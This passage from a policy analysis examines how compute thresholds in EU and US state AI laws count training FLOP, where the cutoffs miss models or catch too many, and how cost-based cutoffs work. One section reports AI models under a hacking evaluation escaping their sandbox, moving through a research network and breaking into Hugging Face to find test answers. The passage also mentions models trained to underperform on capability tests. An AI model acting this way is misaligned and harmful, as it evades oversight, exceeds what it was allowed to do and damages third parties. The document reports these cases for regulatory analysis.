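| Reinforcement learning | Counts under the general principle | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data | Counts, including rejected samples | Does not count if other developers could reuse the data | No specific rule |
| Generating training data that is public | Does not count | Does not count if other developers could reuse the data | No specific rule |
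| Failed experiments | Do not count | Do not count | No specific rule |
| Later training by the same developer | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Later training by another company | Separate test: over a third of the original compute | Added to the original total | Unclear |

A run that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP in pretraining and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning totals 1.1 × 10^26 if both count, so its developer has to publish a model report in California. If only pretraining counts, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, the run falls 20% short of California's 10^26 cutoff. The EU's cutoff is 10^25, which the run passes an eighth of the way through pretraining. Whether reinforcement learning counts therefore only matters in the EU for much smaller runs, such as one with 8 × 10^24 FLOP in pretraining and 3 × 10^24 in reinforcement learning.

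Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to know the total in advance. The developer in the example stays below 10^26 FLOP until two-thirds of the way through that stage. If it had planned only 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, it would have forecast a total of 9.5 × 10^25. If it then doubled that stage because the results were good, it would discover partway through the project that SB 53 applied.

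The Commission's guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning by name, which leaves open whether to count the computation used to generate a model's attempts at its tasks. The model has to generate those attempts before it can learn from them, and this can take most of the computation. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from the move took about 10^11, so a count of the learning alone would have missed more than 99% of the work. They include the search because it produced positions suited to the program's ability at that moment, which would have been much less useful for training anything else. The Commission's rule on privately generated data also suggests that generating the attempts should count. However, the Commission excludes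 the training of reward models, which are separate models that score the attempts.

Erben and colleagues would also let developers ignore minor operations that together take less than 20% of the total compute, unless the authority asks about them. This exemption could exclude the stage that takes a project over the threshold. If a run uses 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP in pretraining and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning makes up 19% of the total. The developer could apparently leave it out and report a total below 10^26, although the full total is 1.05 × 10^26.

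Erben and colleagues differ most from the Commission on model-generated (synthetic) training data. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of the compute needed to train on it, but a developer may generate far more than it keeps. Suppose a model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer selects the best trillion to train a model of the same size. Generating the text takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training takes 1.2 × 10^24. The Commission counts both, including the nine trillion rejected tokens. Erben and colleagues would count only the training, because other developers could reuse the text, and because a company that generates its own data should not be worse off than one that buys it.

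The second reason is a good one, but the preamble to the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. This gives developers an odd incentive to publish their synthetic data. The developer in the example could take 4 × 10^24 FLOP off its total by publishing the trillion tokens it kept, although its competitors could then train on them too.

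A related exclusion covers distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The Commission does not count the computation used to train the larger model, so a powerful distilled model can fall below the EU's cutoff. For example, a distilled model with a total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP stays under the cutoff even if training the larger model took 10^26 FLOP.

Abandoned work is less controversial. Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues leave out failed experiments, since these improve the final model only through what the researchers learned from them. A run that goes wrong and restarts is harder to count. Suppose the chips reach 4 × 10^25 FLOP before the developer notices a fault, returns to a copy of the parameters saved at 3 × 10^25, and finishes from there, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP performed. Erben and colleagues' proposed test would exclude the lost 10^25, which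 had no effect on the final parameters, and give a total of 9.5 × 10^25. The hardware method gives 1.05 × 10^26 unless the developer subtracts the lost stretch. SB 53 counts computing for "the original training run" but does not specify whether that includes discarded work, so it is unclear whether the act would apply in this case.

### Training on top of an existing model

The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pretraining run, whatever its developer does to it later, so compute used for updates counts towards the total even after release. A model released at 8 × 10^24 FLOP passes the EU's cutoff if its developer uses another 3 × 10^24 FLOP to update it over the following year.

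Combining models raises a similar problem. If a developer builds a mixture of experts out of ten models, each trained separately with 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's rule appears to give a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, which gives 10^25. They argue that combining models mostly draws on abilities the components already have. They concede that developers could use their rule to hide computation, and that regulators might then have to go back to adding up the components.

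In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. An outside company that performed 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning on a model pretrained with 8 × 10^25 would have used 37.5%, so it would have to notify the European Commission. The Commission's FAQ explains that the company's documentation would only need to cover the modification. If the company could neither find out nor estimate the original compute, and the model was already on the Commission's list of models with systemic risk, the threshold would drop to a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which gives the company a good reason to find out the original figure.

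The Commission uses a proportion because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed amount would treat large and small models unequally. But one-third looks too high. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its R1 model's training compute after pretraining, mainly to improve the model's reasoning. That is about a quarter of the compute used for pretraining, which is below the threshold, so an outside company could have made the same improvement to DeepSeek's base model without taking on any of a developer's duties. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and has kept the option of changing it.

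California's position is harder to work out. SB 53's definition of a frontier model counts the compute used for later modifications as well as the original run, but its definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that "the person has used" or intends to use. An outside company that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model that another developer had trained with 8 × 10^25 would have produced a frontier model, yet does not seem to be a frontier developer. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have avoided this gap. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025), the version the legislature passed treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and met a minimum cost.

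### Choosing the number

Which projects a cutoff covers depends on what computation counts towards it. If reinforcement learning adds three-eighths to the computation in pretraining, as in the example, a cutoff of 10^26 on the total covers the same projects as one of about 7.3 × 10^25 on pretraining alone. Lawmakers who copy a cutoff from another statute therefore also need to copy the definition of what counts towards it.

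The most direct way to choose a number is to list models that the rule should cover, calculate their training compute and set the cutoff to include them. The Commission did this for a lower cutoff of 10^23 FLOP, which it uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose and subject to the AI Act's lighter duties. The eight models it used had between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It had proposed a different cutoff in its public consultation, but changed it after deciding that several smaller models on the original list were unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had built them purely for research. The Commission also considers what a model can do, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to play chess is not general-purpose.

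The set of most advanced models changes every year. Heim and Koessler describe three possible cutoffs. In 2024, a cutoff of 10^26 exceeded the training compute of every officially known model, so it would cover only new models trained with more compute than any of those, whose abilities are the hardest to predict. A cutoff of 10^25 also covered the leading models of the day. A cutoff of 10^24 would have provided a wide margin of safety but covered many models needlessly. Heim and Koessler also suggest that regulators could lower the cutoff by a factor of about ten to allow for future improvements in the techniques developers apply after pretraining.

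A fixed cutoff covers more models as training runs grow. At four- to fivefold growth a year, the largest runs become ten times larger in about a year and a half, so a cutoff that caught only future models in 2024 could be catching ordinary leading models by 2026. Better training methods are a reason to lower the cutoff, because they let developers reach the same ability with less computation. But computation is also getting cheaper, which brings more and smaller companies within reach of the cutoff and is a reason to raise it.

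Erben and colleagues think a cutoff should catch the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommended raising the EU's to 10^26 because they expected 10^25 to catch too many. They projected the number of models above 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007. The public count has been lower, with about 18 models above 10^25 on Epoch AI's list in May 2026, which is within their target range. Undisclosed models would add to that number, but on this evidence the EU had no urgent need to raise its cutoff.

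Specialised models may need a different compute cutoff or none. Heim and Koessler were unsure about the lower figure that Executive Order 14110 set for biological models. These models generally take about a hundredth of the computation that general models do, so a low cutoff could cover many research groups. Researchers also had less evidence that more computation reliably makes biological models more capable, and data quality matters more.

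### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute cutoffs, and Pistillo and colleagues reach much the same conclusions in an article from the Institute for Law & AI. The two endorsements are not independent, because Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers. He also co-wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre.

One of the main arguments for compute thresholds is that developers know early how much compute a training run will use. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer plans its infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training, runs small experiments to test the design 2 to 6 weeks before, and commits the chips in the last two weeks. The Commission accordingly tells developers to estimate their training compute before the large pretraining run starts.

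Training compute is also a single quantity that a developer can calculate easily. The number of parameters is a poorer guide to capability, though it looks just as simple. A mixture-of-experts model can have many more parameters without being correspondingly more capable, and developers can prune parameters from a finished model with little loss of ability. Some researchers prefer "effective compute", which adjusts the total for improvements in training methods. This can track ability more closely, but researchers haven't agreed on which performance measure to use, and a developer needs a trained model before it can make the adjustment. Publishing the result could also show competitors how far the developer's methods have advanced.

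A developer that substantially cuts its training compute to stay below a cutoff, using the same methods, will end up with a weaker model. Capability tests are easier to evade, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability that the test is meant to detect. The loss from cutting compute is smaller for projects just above the cutoff. A developer that plans to use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP can shorten its run by a tenth to stay below 10^26, which sets it back by less than a month at the recent rate of growth in training compute. Developers can also use exclusions from the count, such as the one for published synthetic data, to stay below the cutoff.

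Finally, a high compute cutoff spares small developers without requiring anyone to define "small", because most start-ups and universities cannot afford to reach it. That protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years.

Pistillo and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, see the cutoff as only a first filter, and want any law that sets one to include a way to update it. They also suggest that courts could consider training compute even if no statute sets a cutoff. In a negligence case, for example, it could be evidence that the developer should have foreseen the harm.

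### What has changed since 2024

Heim and Koessler gave three reasons for counting pretraining alone. Scaling laws described only pretraining, fine-tuning took very little computation, and measuring computation again for every modified version would be impractical. DeepSeek's 20% undermines the claim about fine-tuning. The Commission has dealt with most of the practical problem by exempting outside companies that make smaller modifications. The point about scaling laws is still partly valid, but it is now an argument against compute cutoffs in general, because the total becomes a less reliable guide to ability as more of it comes from stages with less well-established scaling laws. Heim's own position has changed, and the 2025 study includes reinforcement learning in the count.

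Heim and Koessler also expected that improvements after pretraining would not let a model catch up with models trained on vastly more computation. Erben and colleagues describe results that make this less certain. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on a standard test of mathematical reasoning. Researchers later raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68% with extra training that used only about 2% of the original computation. Small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects, and extensive pretraining still appears necessary for the later stages to work well, so the evidence does not completely overturn Heim and Koessler's 2024 view. But Erben and colleagues conclude that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, and they write that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

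The function of the American cutoff of 10^26 operations has also changed. In 2024 it gave early warning of the next generation of models, but New York and Illinois will start applying it in January 2027, after leading developers have already passed it.

The claim that developers know their total compute before training may weaken next. It holds when a developer fixes the number of tokens, reserves the chips and runs them for a few months. Erben and colleagues expect some developers to move towards continuous training, updating a model without a clear start or finish. The total then rises gradually, and no single decision takes it past the cutoff. For such projects, they suggest that a developer should have to notify once it commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the cutoff within a set period.

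## What compute cutoffs miss and what they catch needlessly

In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some of these were among the most capable models available. California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model. If McCandlish counted compute as those states do, some of the most capable models are not frontier models under their laws.

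McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not say which computation Anthropic had included. A developer that counted only pretraining could truthfully say "less than 10^26" of a model that exceeds that cutoff under California's SB 53, which also counts reinforcement learning. Anthropic has good reason to use the legal definition, since its duties depend on it, but outsiders can't check whether it did. The statement also doesn't show whether the models exceed the EU's cutoff of 10^25, since 9 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^25 are both less than 10^26.

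Anthropic itself probably remains covered. A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 once it starts training a model above 10^26, and "most" suggests that Anthropic has trained at least one. That status brings a duty to publish a safety framework. Model reports and incident reports are tied to individual models, so a company can be subject to the act without owing either report for its best-known product.

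Earlier estimates from outside the companies are consistent with this. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported that analysts put only a few models above 10^26. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the largest training runs had probably passed that figure in 2025. Outsiders could not see that some models below 10^26 were as good as those above it.

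### Incidents outside the law

California's Government Operations Agency identified the same problem by looking at incidents. Its November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, found that the 10^26 threshold had left some incidents outside the scope of SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report followed dozens of cases in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Under SB 53, only incidents involving frontier models can count as critical safety incidents, so an escape by a model below the threshold does not count, however much damage it does.

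The best-known case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a full account. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, ran in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for fetching software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials. OpenAI says the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face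 detected and stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to state officials, the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold does not depend on FLOP. The act requires a report on loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, or if the harm amounts to a catastrophe, and neither happened here. KQED adds that the act excludes safety evaluations of this kind, although in the act's text that exclusion applies only to the clause on models that deceive their developer. OpenAI would not have had to file an incident report with California even if its unreleased model had exceeded the compute threshold tenfold.

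So the incident is weaker evidence against the cutoff than it first appears, because it would have gone unreported even with a cutoff of 10^25 or no cutoff at all. But the compute line may soon matter more. In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways of extending reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The November report proposes that developers report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The deadline would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). If legislators adopt this without changing the definition of a frontier model, the developer of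 a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP will have 48 hours to report an escape, while the developer of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP will not have to report an identical one.

It isn't clear whether the agencies want to keep the cutoff. The governor's office says the proposed safety standards would bind all AI companies, but Wiblin thinks they would apply to large frontier companies.

California's lawmakers knew in 2025 that SB 53 would leave a gap in coverage. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly lists the amendments that narrowed the bill. One removed foundation models below the compute threshold. Another ended the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, and instead had the Department of Technology make yearly recommendations to the legislature. The act's findings, in AGORA's copy, acknowledge that models from smaller companies,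 or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Lawmakers did not foresee that the gap would also include models at the frontier.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and treats the choice of which companies to cover as still open. Missed cases are especially damaging under this kind of law, because it loses most of its value if the informative cases fall outside it.

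### Better training methods

Training compute can become a less reliable indicator of ability for several reasons, and the best measured is that training methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

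A tenfold fall takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, halvings. Hence:

years until 10^26-level ability takes 10^25 FLOP ≈ 3.3 × halving time in years

| Halving time | Fall in required compute each year | Years for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.4 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.9 |

At the middle rate, a developer in spring 2027 could use 10^25 FLOP to match a model that took 10^26 FLOP in January 2025. So if 10^26 was the right threshold at the start of 2025, the threshold should be 10^25 a few months after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

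The computation that a dollar buys also doubles about every two years. Over 2.2 years, better methods would cut the cost of matching a run by a factor of ten, and cheaper computation would cut it by a further factor of a little over two. A run that costs $220 million today, as in the example with rented A100 chips, would then cost only about $10 million to match.

The estimate calls for some caution because its data end in 2023 and it describes how well models predict text, which is only an indirect measure of how well they hack or design molecules. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tried to reproduce the gains by experiment and traced most of them to the switch to the transformer architecture, whose advantage grows with the size of the run. By its account, progress for small models has been much slower than the eight-month figure implies, so a company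 with a modest budget may need well over two years to match an earlier frontier model. Progress in reinforcement learning could shorten that wait, but nobody has measured it over a comparable period.

A shortage of data gives developers another reason to stay below 10^26 FLOP. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) estimated that leading models used around 15 trillion tokens of text, out of an estimated world stock of 300 trillion, and reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all found their latest large pretraining runs disappointing. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a run on 15 trillion tokens reaches 10^26 FLOP only if the model has about 1.1 trillion active parameters. The developer then pays to run all of those parameters for every token a customer generates. A model with 200 billion active parameters costs less than a fifth as much to run, and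 pretraining it on the same text takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Computation spent in use

All the cutoffs in force count only the computation spent on training, but how a model is used has become a second source of ability. A model can reason at length before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Developers can also connect it to tools and a persistent memory so that it works as an agent on long tasks. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier.

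Even heavy use of a model takes little compute compared with training it. A model with 200 billion active parameters uses about 4 × 10^11 FLOP to generate a token, so a 500-token answer takes 2 × 10^14. A thousand attempts at a hard problem, each 100,000 tokens long, take 4 × 10^19, which is 200,000 times as much as the short answer but less than a millionth of a 10^26-FLOP training run. A user with a few thousand dollars can therefore get far more out of a model than a casual user does, without any change in its training compute. Ansari suggests that an ability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might need only 10^24 in one that reasons or samples repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the ratio surely varies by task. Extra attempts help most where someone can check the result automatically, as with a mathematical proof or an attempted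 break-in.

Caputo foresaw part of this difficulty in January 2025, warning that the phrase "cumulative compute used for training" in the EU's AI Act would have to be read very broadly to cover reasoning models. The European Commission's later guidelines count compute from stages after pretraining. They could not count compute from a model's use, because the Act classifies models. Caputo points out that systems and agents built around models may be replacing models themselves as the main source of risk.

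Adding the compute used to run a model to the total would create new problems. A developer can't know before release how much customers will use a model, so the count would no longer give early warning. The total would also rise with the model's popularity. At 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a service that generates a trillion tokens a day would use 10^26 FLOP in about 250 days, even if every request were harmless. Ansari adds that large training jobs belong to a few identifiable customers, whereas use consists of enormous numbers of small requests, often sent by other software. Ansari also argues that monitoring those requests intrudes on users' privacy, while monitoring training does not. California's proposal that developers report how they divide their computing power avoids that intrusion because it concerns the company's own totals.

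### Abilities taken over from another model

A model can also gain ability from the compute used to train another model, as in distillation, where a small model trains on a larger model's answers. Those answers often contain worked reasoning, so the small model can learn more per token from them than from ordinary internet text.

Suppose training the larger model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and training the smaller one took 2 × 10^25. Both models exceed the EU threshold. Only the larger one clearly exceeds the threshold in the American states, because SB 53 counts a model's original training run and later modifications but does not mention computation spent on a different model.

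How much this matters depends on who trains the smaller model. If the same developer trains both, the state can learn a good deal about the smaller one from the report on the larger one, since their abilities overlap. If another company trained the smaller model, that company may have filed nothing. Compression adds to the difficulty because, as Ansari notes, developers can fit abilities that once needed a data centre into models that run on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can observe their use.

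One remedy would be to count the larger model's training compute toward every model that learned from it. This would catch the missed cases, but also many models that don't need to be reported. If fifty models learned from the one that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, all fifty would exceed the states' threshold, including models small enough to run on a phone and able to do little beyond summarising email. This makes the Commission's decision to leave out the larger model's compute easier to defend, although it means missing some models that should be reported.

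### How many models will pass each line

Safety researchers have given less attention to the models that cutoffs catch needlessly than to those they miss, but needless catches have been industry's main complaint. The number of needless catches depends first on how many models pass each cutoff.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% intervals). *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projects about ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. In both forecasts, the number of new models above a fixed threshold rises each year, because the largest runs exceed it by a growing margin.

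So far the public count is well below the forecasts. Epoch AI's own list had three models above 10^26 in May 2026. Developers may have stopped publishing their totals, which seemed the more likely explanation until December. McCandlish's disclosure makes it more plausible that part of the shortfall is real, since at least one leading developer released most of its models below that threshold. The forecasts for 2028 and 2030 extend a trend of growing training runs, so they will be too high if developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute.

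The forecasts count models, not the companies that would bear the burden. Fifty models above 10^25 in a year could come from ten large developers releasing five each, with no start-ups affected. The total cost also depends on what developers must do for each model. If each notice costs $50,000, the upper forecast of 306 models above 10^25 implies a total of about $15 million by the end of 2028, which is trivial for this industry. If each model needs a full programme of testing and audits at $5 million, the total is about $1.5 billion.

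It is harder to say whether these cases would be needless, because a model that seems small enough to exempt in 2028 could be as capable as the largest models of 2025. If the largest runs passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and kept growing fourfold a year, they would reach 6.4 × 10^27 in 2028, which is 640 times the compute of a 10^25 run. But if the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, training would become about 23 times more efficient over those three years. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would then be as capable as one trained with 2.3 × 10^26 in 2025. Even at the slowest rate in the table, it would match a 2025 model trained with about 6 × 10^25.

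People who disagree about cutoffs often disagree, without noticing, about which abilities are dangerous. If the danger lies in abilities that nobody has dealt with before, a cutoff catches the 2028 model needlessly, because authorities will have had three years to study similar models and society will have had the same time to prepare. If the danger lies in a fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, the model is still dangerous however many better ones exist, and more companies will have that ability by then. The wording of the state laws favours the second view, because it defines a catastrophe by deaths and damage, regardless of how advanced the model is compared with its rivals.

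A cutoff that moves with the largest run suits the first view. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date would catch a steady, manageable 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But if the largest run had reached 10^27 FLOP by now, the rule would exempt everything below 10^26, including the frontier Claude models in McCandlish's disclosure.

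### Sacks's objection to 10^25

In October 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the lower cutoff in a draft federal bill, which would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Sacks says Anthropic wrote the bill. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but argued that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

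Falling computing costs could eventually bring training runs of 10^25 FLOP within reach of start-ups. With A100 chips at a dollar an hour, such a run costs about $22 million. If the price of computation halves every two years, that falls to $11 million in 2028 and $5.5 million in 2030, which a well-funded start-up could spend on a single run.

Most AI start-ups do not train large models from scratch. They buy access to someone else's model or adapt an open one, so whether a 10^25 FLOP rule reaches "most of Silicon Valley" depends almost entirely on how it treats adaptation. Suppose a start-up spends $50,000 fine-tuning an open model that another company pretrained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the law assigns the whole total to whoever modified the model last, the start-up immediately becomes a frontier developer, and Sacks's prediction comes true much sooner than he suggested. Under the EU's one-third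 rule, the start-up would have none of a developer's duties until it had used another 10^25 FLOP of its own, at a cost of about $22 million. Sacks's objection is therefore a strong reason to draft the adaptation rule carefully, but a fairly weak reason to reject the 10^25 threshold.

European experience supports this reading so far. The EU's duties have applied to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP since August 2025. In May 2026, about 18 models were publicly known to exceed that threshold, too few to include most Silicon Valley companies.

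### Whether the first-filter defence survives

Supporters of compute cutoffs have mostly conceded that the cutoffs are crude and defended them as a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 essay, makes this argument well. It followed Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Newsom wrote that the bill's focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security".

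The essay concerns risks from abilities that no model has yet but future ones may develop. It argues that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most computation, so such abilities would probably appear first in models trained with more computation than any before them. An authority should therefore require tests of every model above a compute threshold and impose restrictions only where the tests find dangerous abilities. If tests find none at one level, the authority can raise the threshold. Without a threshold, every new model would have to be tested, requiring thousands of evaluations that large companies could afford but many start-ups could not. Other filters, such as the number of users, track ability even less closely than compute does.

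The part about cost has held up, because nobody has found a way to test every model cheaply. Ansari, who is far more sceptical about training compute, still considers thresholds a useful pre-screen. But the premise that frontier models are simply those trained with the most computation no longer holds if some frontier models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP while the largest runs took more.

The damage is worse than under a single-stage rule because a filter's two kinds of error are unequal. If the filter catches a model needlessly, the developer loses some time and money, but testing can correct the error and the authority then clears the model. A missed case is not corrected later, because nobody tests a model that the filter has let through. Suppose the filter picks out 60% of dangerous models and the tests recognise 90% of those, so that the authority finds 54% of dangerous models. Perfect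 tests would raise this only to 60%, while moving the cutoff so that the filter picks out 95% would raise it to about 86% with the same tests.

A first filter should therefore have a low threshold and require little of developers. The American states set theirs too high, at 10^26, ten times the EU's, even though most of what they require of developers below the $500 million revenue test is to publish a web page of basic facts and report disasters. The case for using compute as a first filter is much stronger at the EU's threshold, which on present evidence catches a few dozen models at most. There is no sign yet of a frontier model below it, though McCandlish's statement doesn't rule one out.

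The 2024 essay already acknowledged that reasoning models might loosen the link between training compute and ability, and suggested that a law could also cover any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold. It called this "a bit of a fudge". The clause is hard for a developer to apply in advance, because it has to train a model before it can compare it with others. But the clause can cover a model that turns out to be more capable than expected from its training compute, which no compute threshold can do. The European Commission can already designate such a model. California's attorney general might have been able to extend the state's law to its developer by regulation, but the legislature struck out that power in 2025.

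## Setting a cutoff on revenue, research spending or training cost

Lawmakers who doubt that a FLOP count picks out the right developers can replace or supplement it with a financial threshold. American bills have set thresholds on the cost of a training run, the developer's revenue, and its spending on AI development. These thresholds measure a developer's resources more directly than its models' capabilities, though they look simple to apply because companies already keep financial records for investors, auditors and tax authorities.

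### The cost of a training run

According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), California's vetoed bill would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million. The developer would have had to make a reasonable assessment of the cost, using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. The cost threshold for fine-tuned versions of a covered model was $10 million.

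The cost test was a late addition. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that an amendment added the $100 million threshold because critics expected the compute cutoff to reach well beyond frontier models as computation became cheaper.

Valuing compute at market prices avoids a problem with measuring actual spending. A developer that owns its chips pays for hardware, buildings and electricity over several years and never receives an invoice for a particular run. A developer that rents chips from its parent company pays whatever the parent charges. Suppose a run takes 50 million chip-hours and the market price is $3 an hour. Under SB 1047, the cost would have been $150 million, even if the parent charged its laboratory only $1 an hour and so the laboratory's accounts showed $50 million.

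The drawback of this solution is that the figure doesn't appear in any company's accounts. To check it, an official would need the developer's record of chip-hours, which is most of what a FLOP count requires, and would then have to decide which market prices to average. Those prices can differ a good deal between chips reserved for a year and chips rented by the hour. Developers had a second reason to estimate low. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill that also summarises SB 1047, SB 1047's penalties for certain harms could reach 10% of the model's compute cost for a first offence and 30% for a repeat.

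Developers could apply SB 1047's training-cost test before training began, which was when the bill required a written safety protocol. They could estimate the cost once they had planned the run, and a fall in prices during training could not remove the model from the bill's coverage. However, the test ignored spending on staff, data and failed experiments. A model also had to meet the bill's compute threshold, so the cost test could not extend coverage to any model below 10^26 FLOP.

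New York's RAISE Act began with a similar $100 million floor on compute cost. The Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced it with California's newer language, so none of the three state laws now uses training cost.

### Converting FLOP into dollars

The conversion needs two facts about the chips, their useful speed and their hourly price:

cost = training compute ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

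A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, as in the earlier example of 10,000 chips. The prices below are assumptions chosen to show how much the result depends on them.

| Useful FLOP per second per chip | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | FLOP that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^14 | $2 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
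| 4 × 10^14 | $4 | $278 million | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 10^15 (2.5 times as fast) | $4 | $111 million | 9 × 10^25 |

With a cutoff set only in dollars, whether a training run is covered would depend on chip rental prices. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP costs $69 million when chips rent for $2 an hour and $139 million when they rent for $4. A $100 million cutoff would cover the run only at the higher price, although the model would be the same.

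The cost of computation falls over longer periods, so a fixed dollar cutoff corresponds to more and more FLOP. SB 1047 required a model to exceed both a compute cutoff and a cost cutoff, so whichever was harder to reach determined whether the model was covered. With the slower chips in the table, 10^26 FLOP costs more than $100 million at any price above $1.44 per chip-hour, so the compute cutoff determines coverage. Below $1.44, the cost cutoff does. If the cost of 10^26 FLOP starts at $139 million and halves every two years, the switch happens within a year. After four years, 10^26 FLOP costs $35 million, and a developer has to use 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP before SB 1047 covers its model.

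SB 1047 would have made the drift slightly worse by raising its $100 million threshold each year with California's consumer prices, which at 3% inflation would add 13% over four years. From January 2027 a state agency could have changed the FLOP threshold by regulation but not the dollar threshold, so it could not have adjusted the cost test if that test had come to determine which models were covered.

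If a dollar cutoff is meant to spare small companies, it should rise in FLOP terms as computation gets cheaper. But that rise is a problem if the cutoff is meant to identify dangerous models, because better training methods also reduce the computation a developer needs. If that need halves every eight months while computation keeps getting cheaper, matching today's $139 million run will cost about $9 million in two years, far below a $100 million cutoff.

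### Revenue

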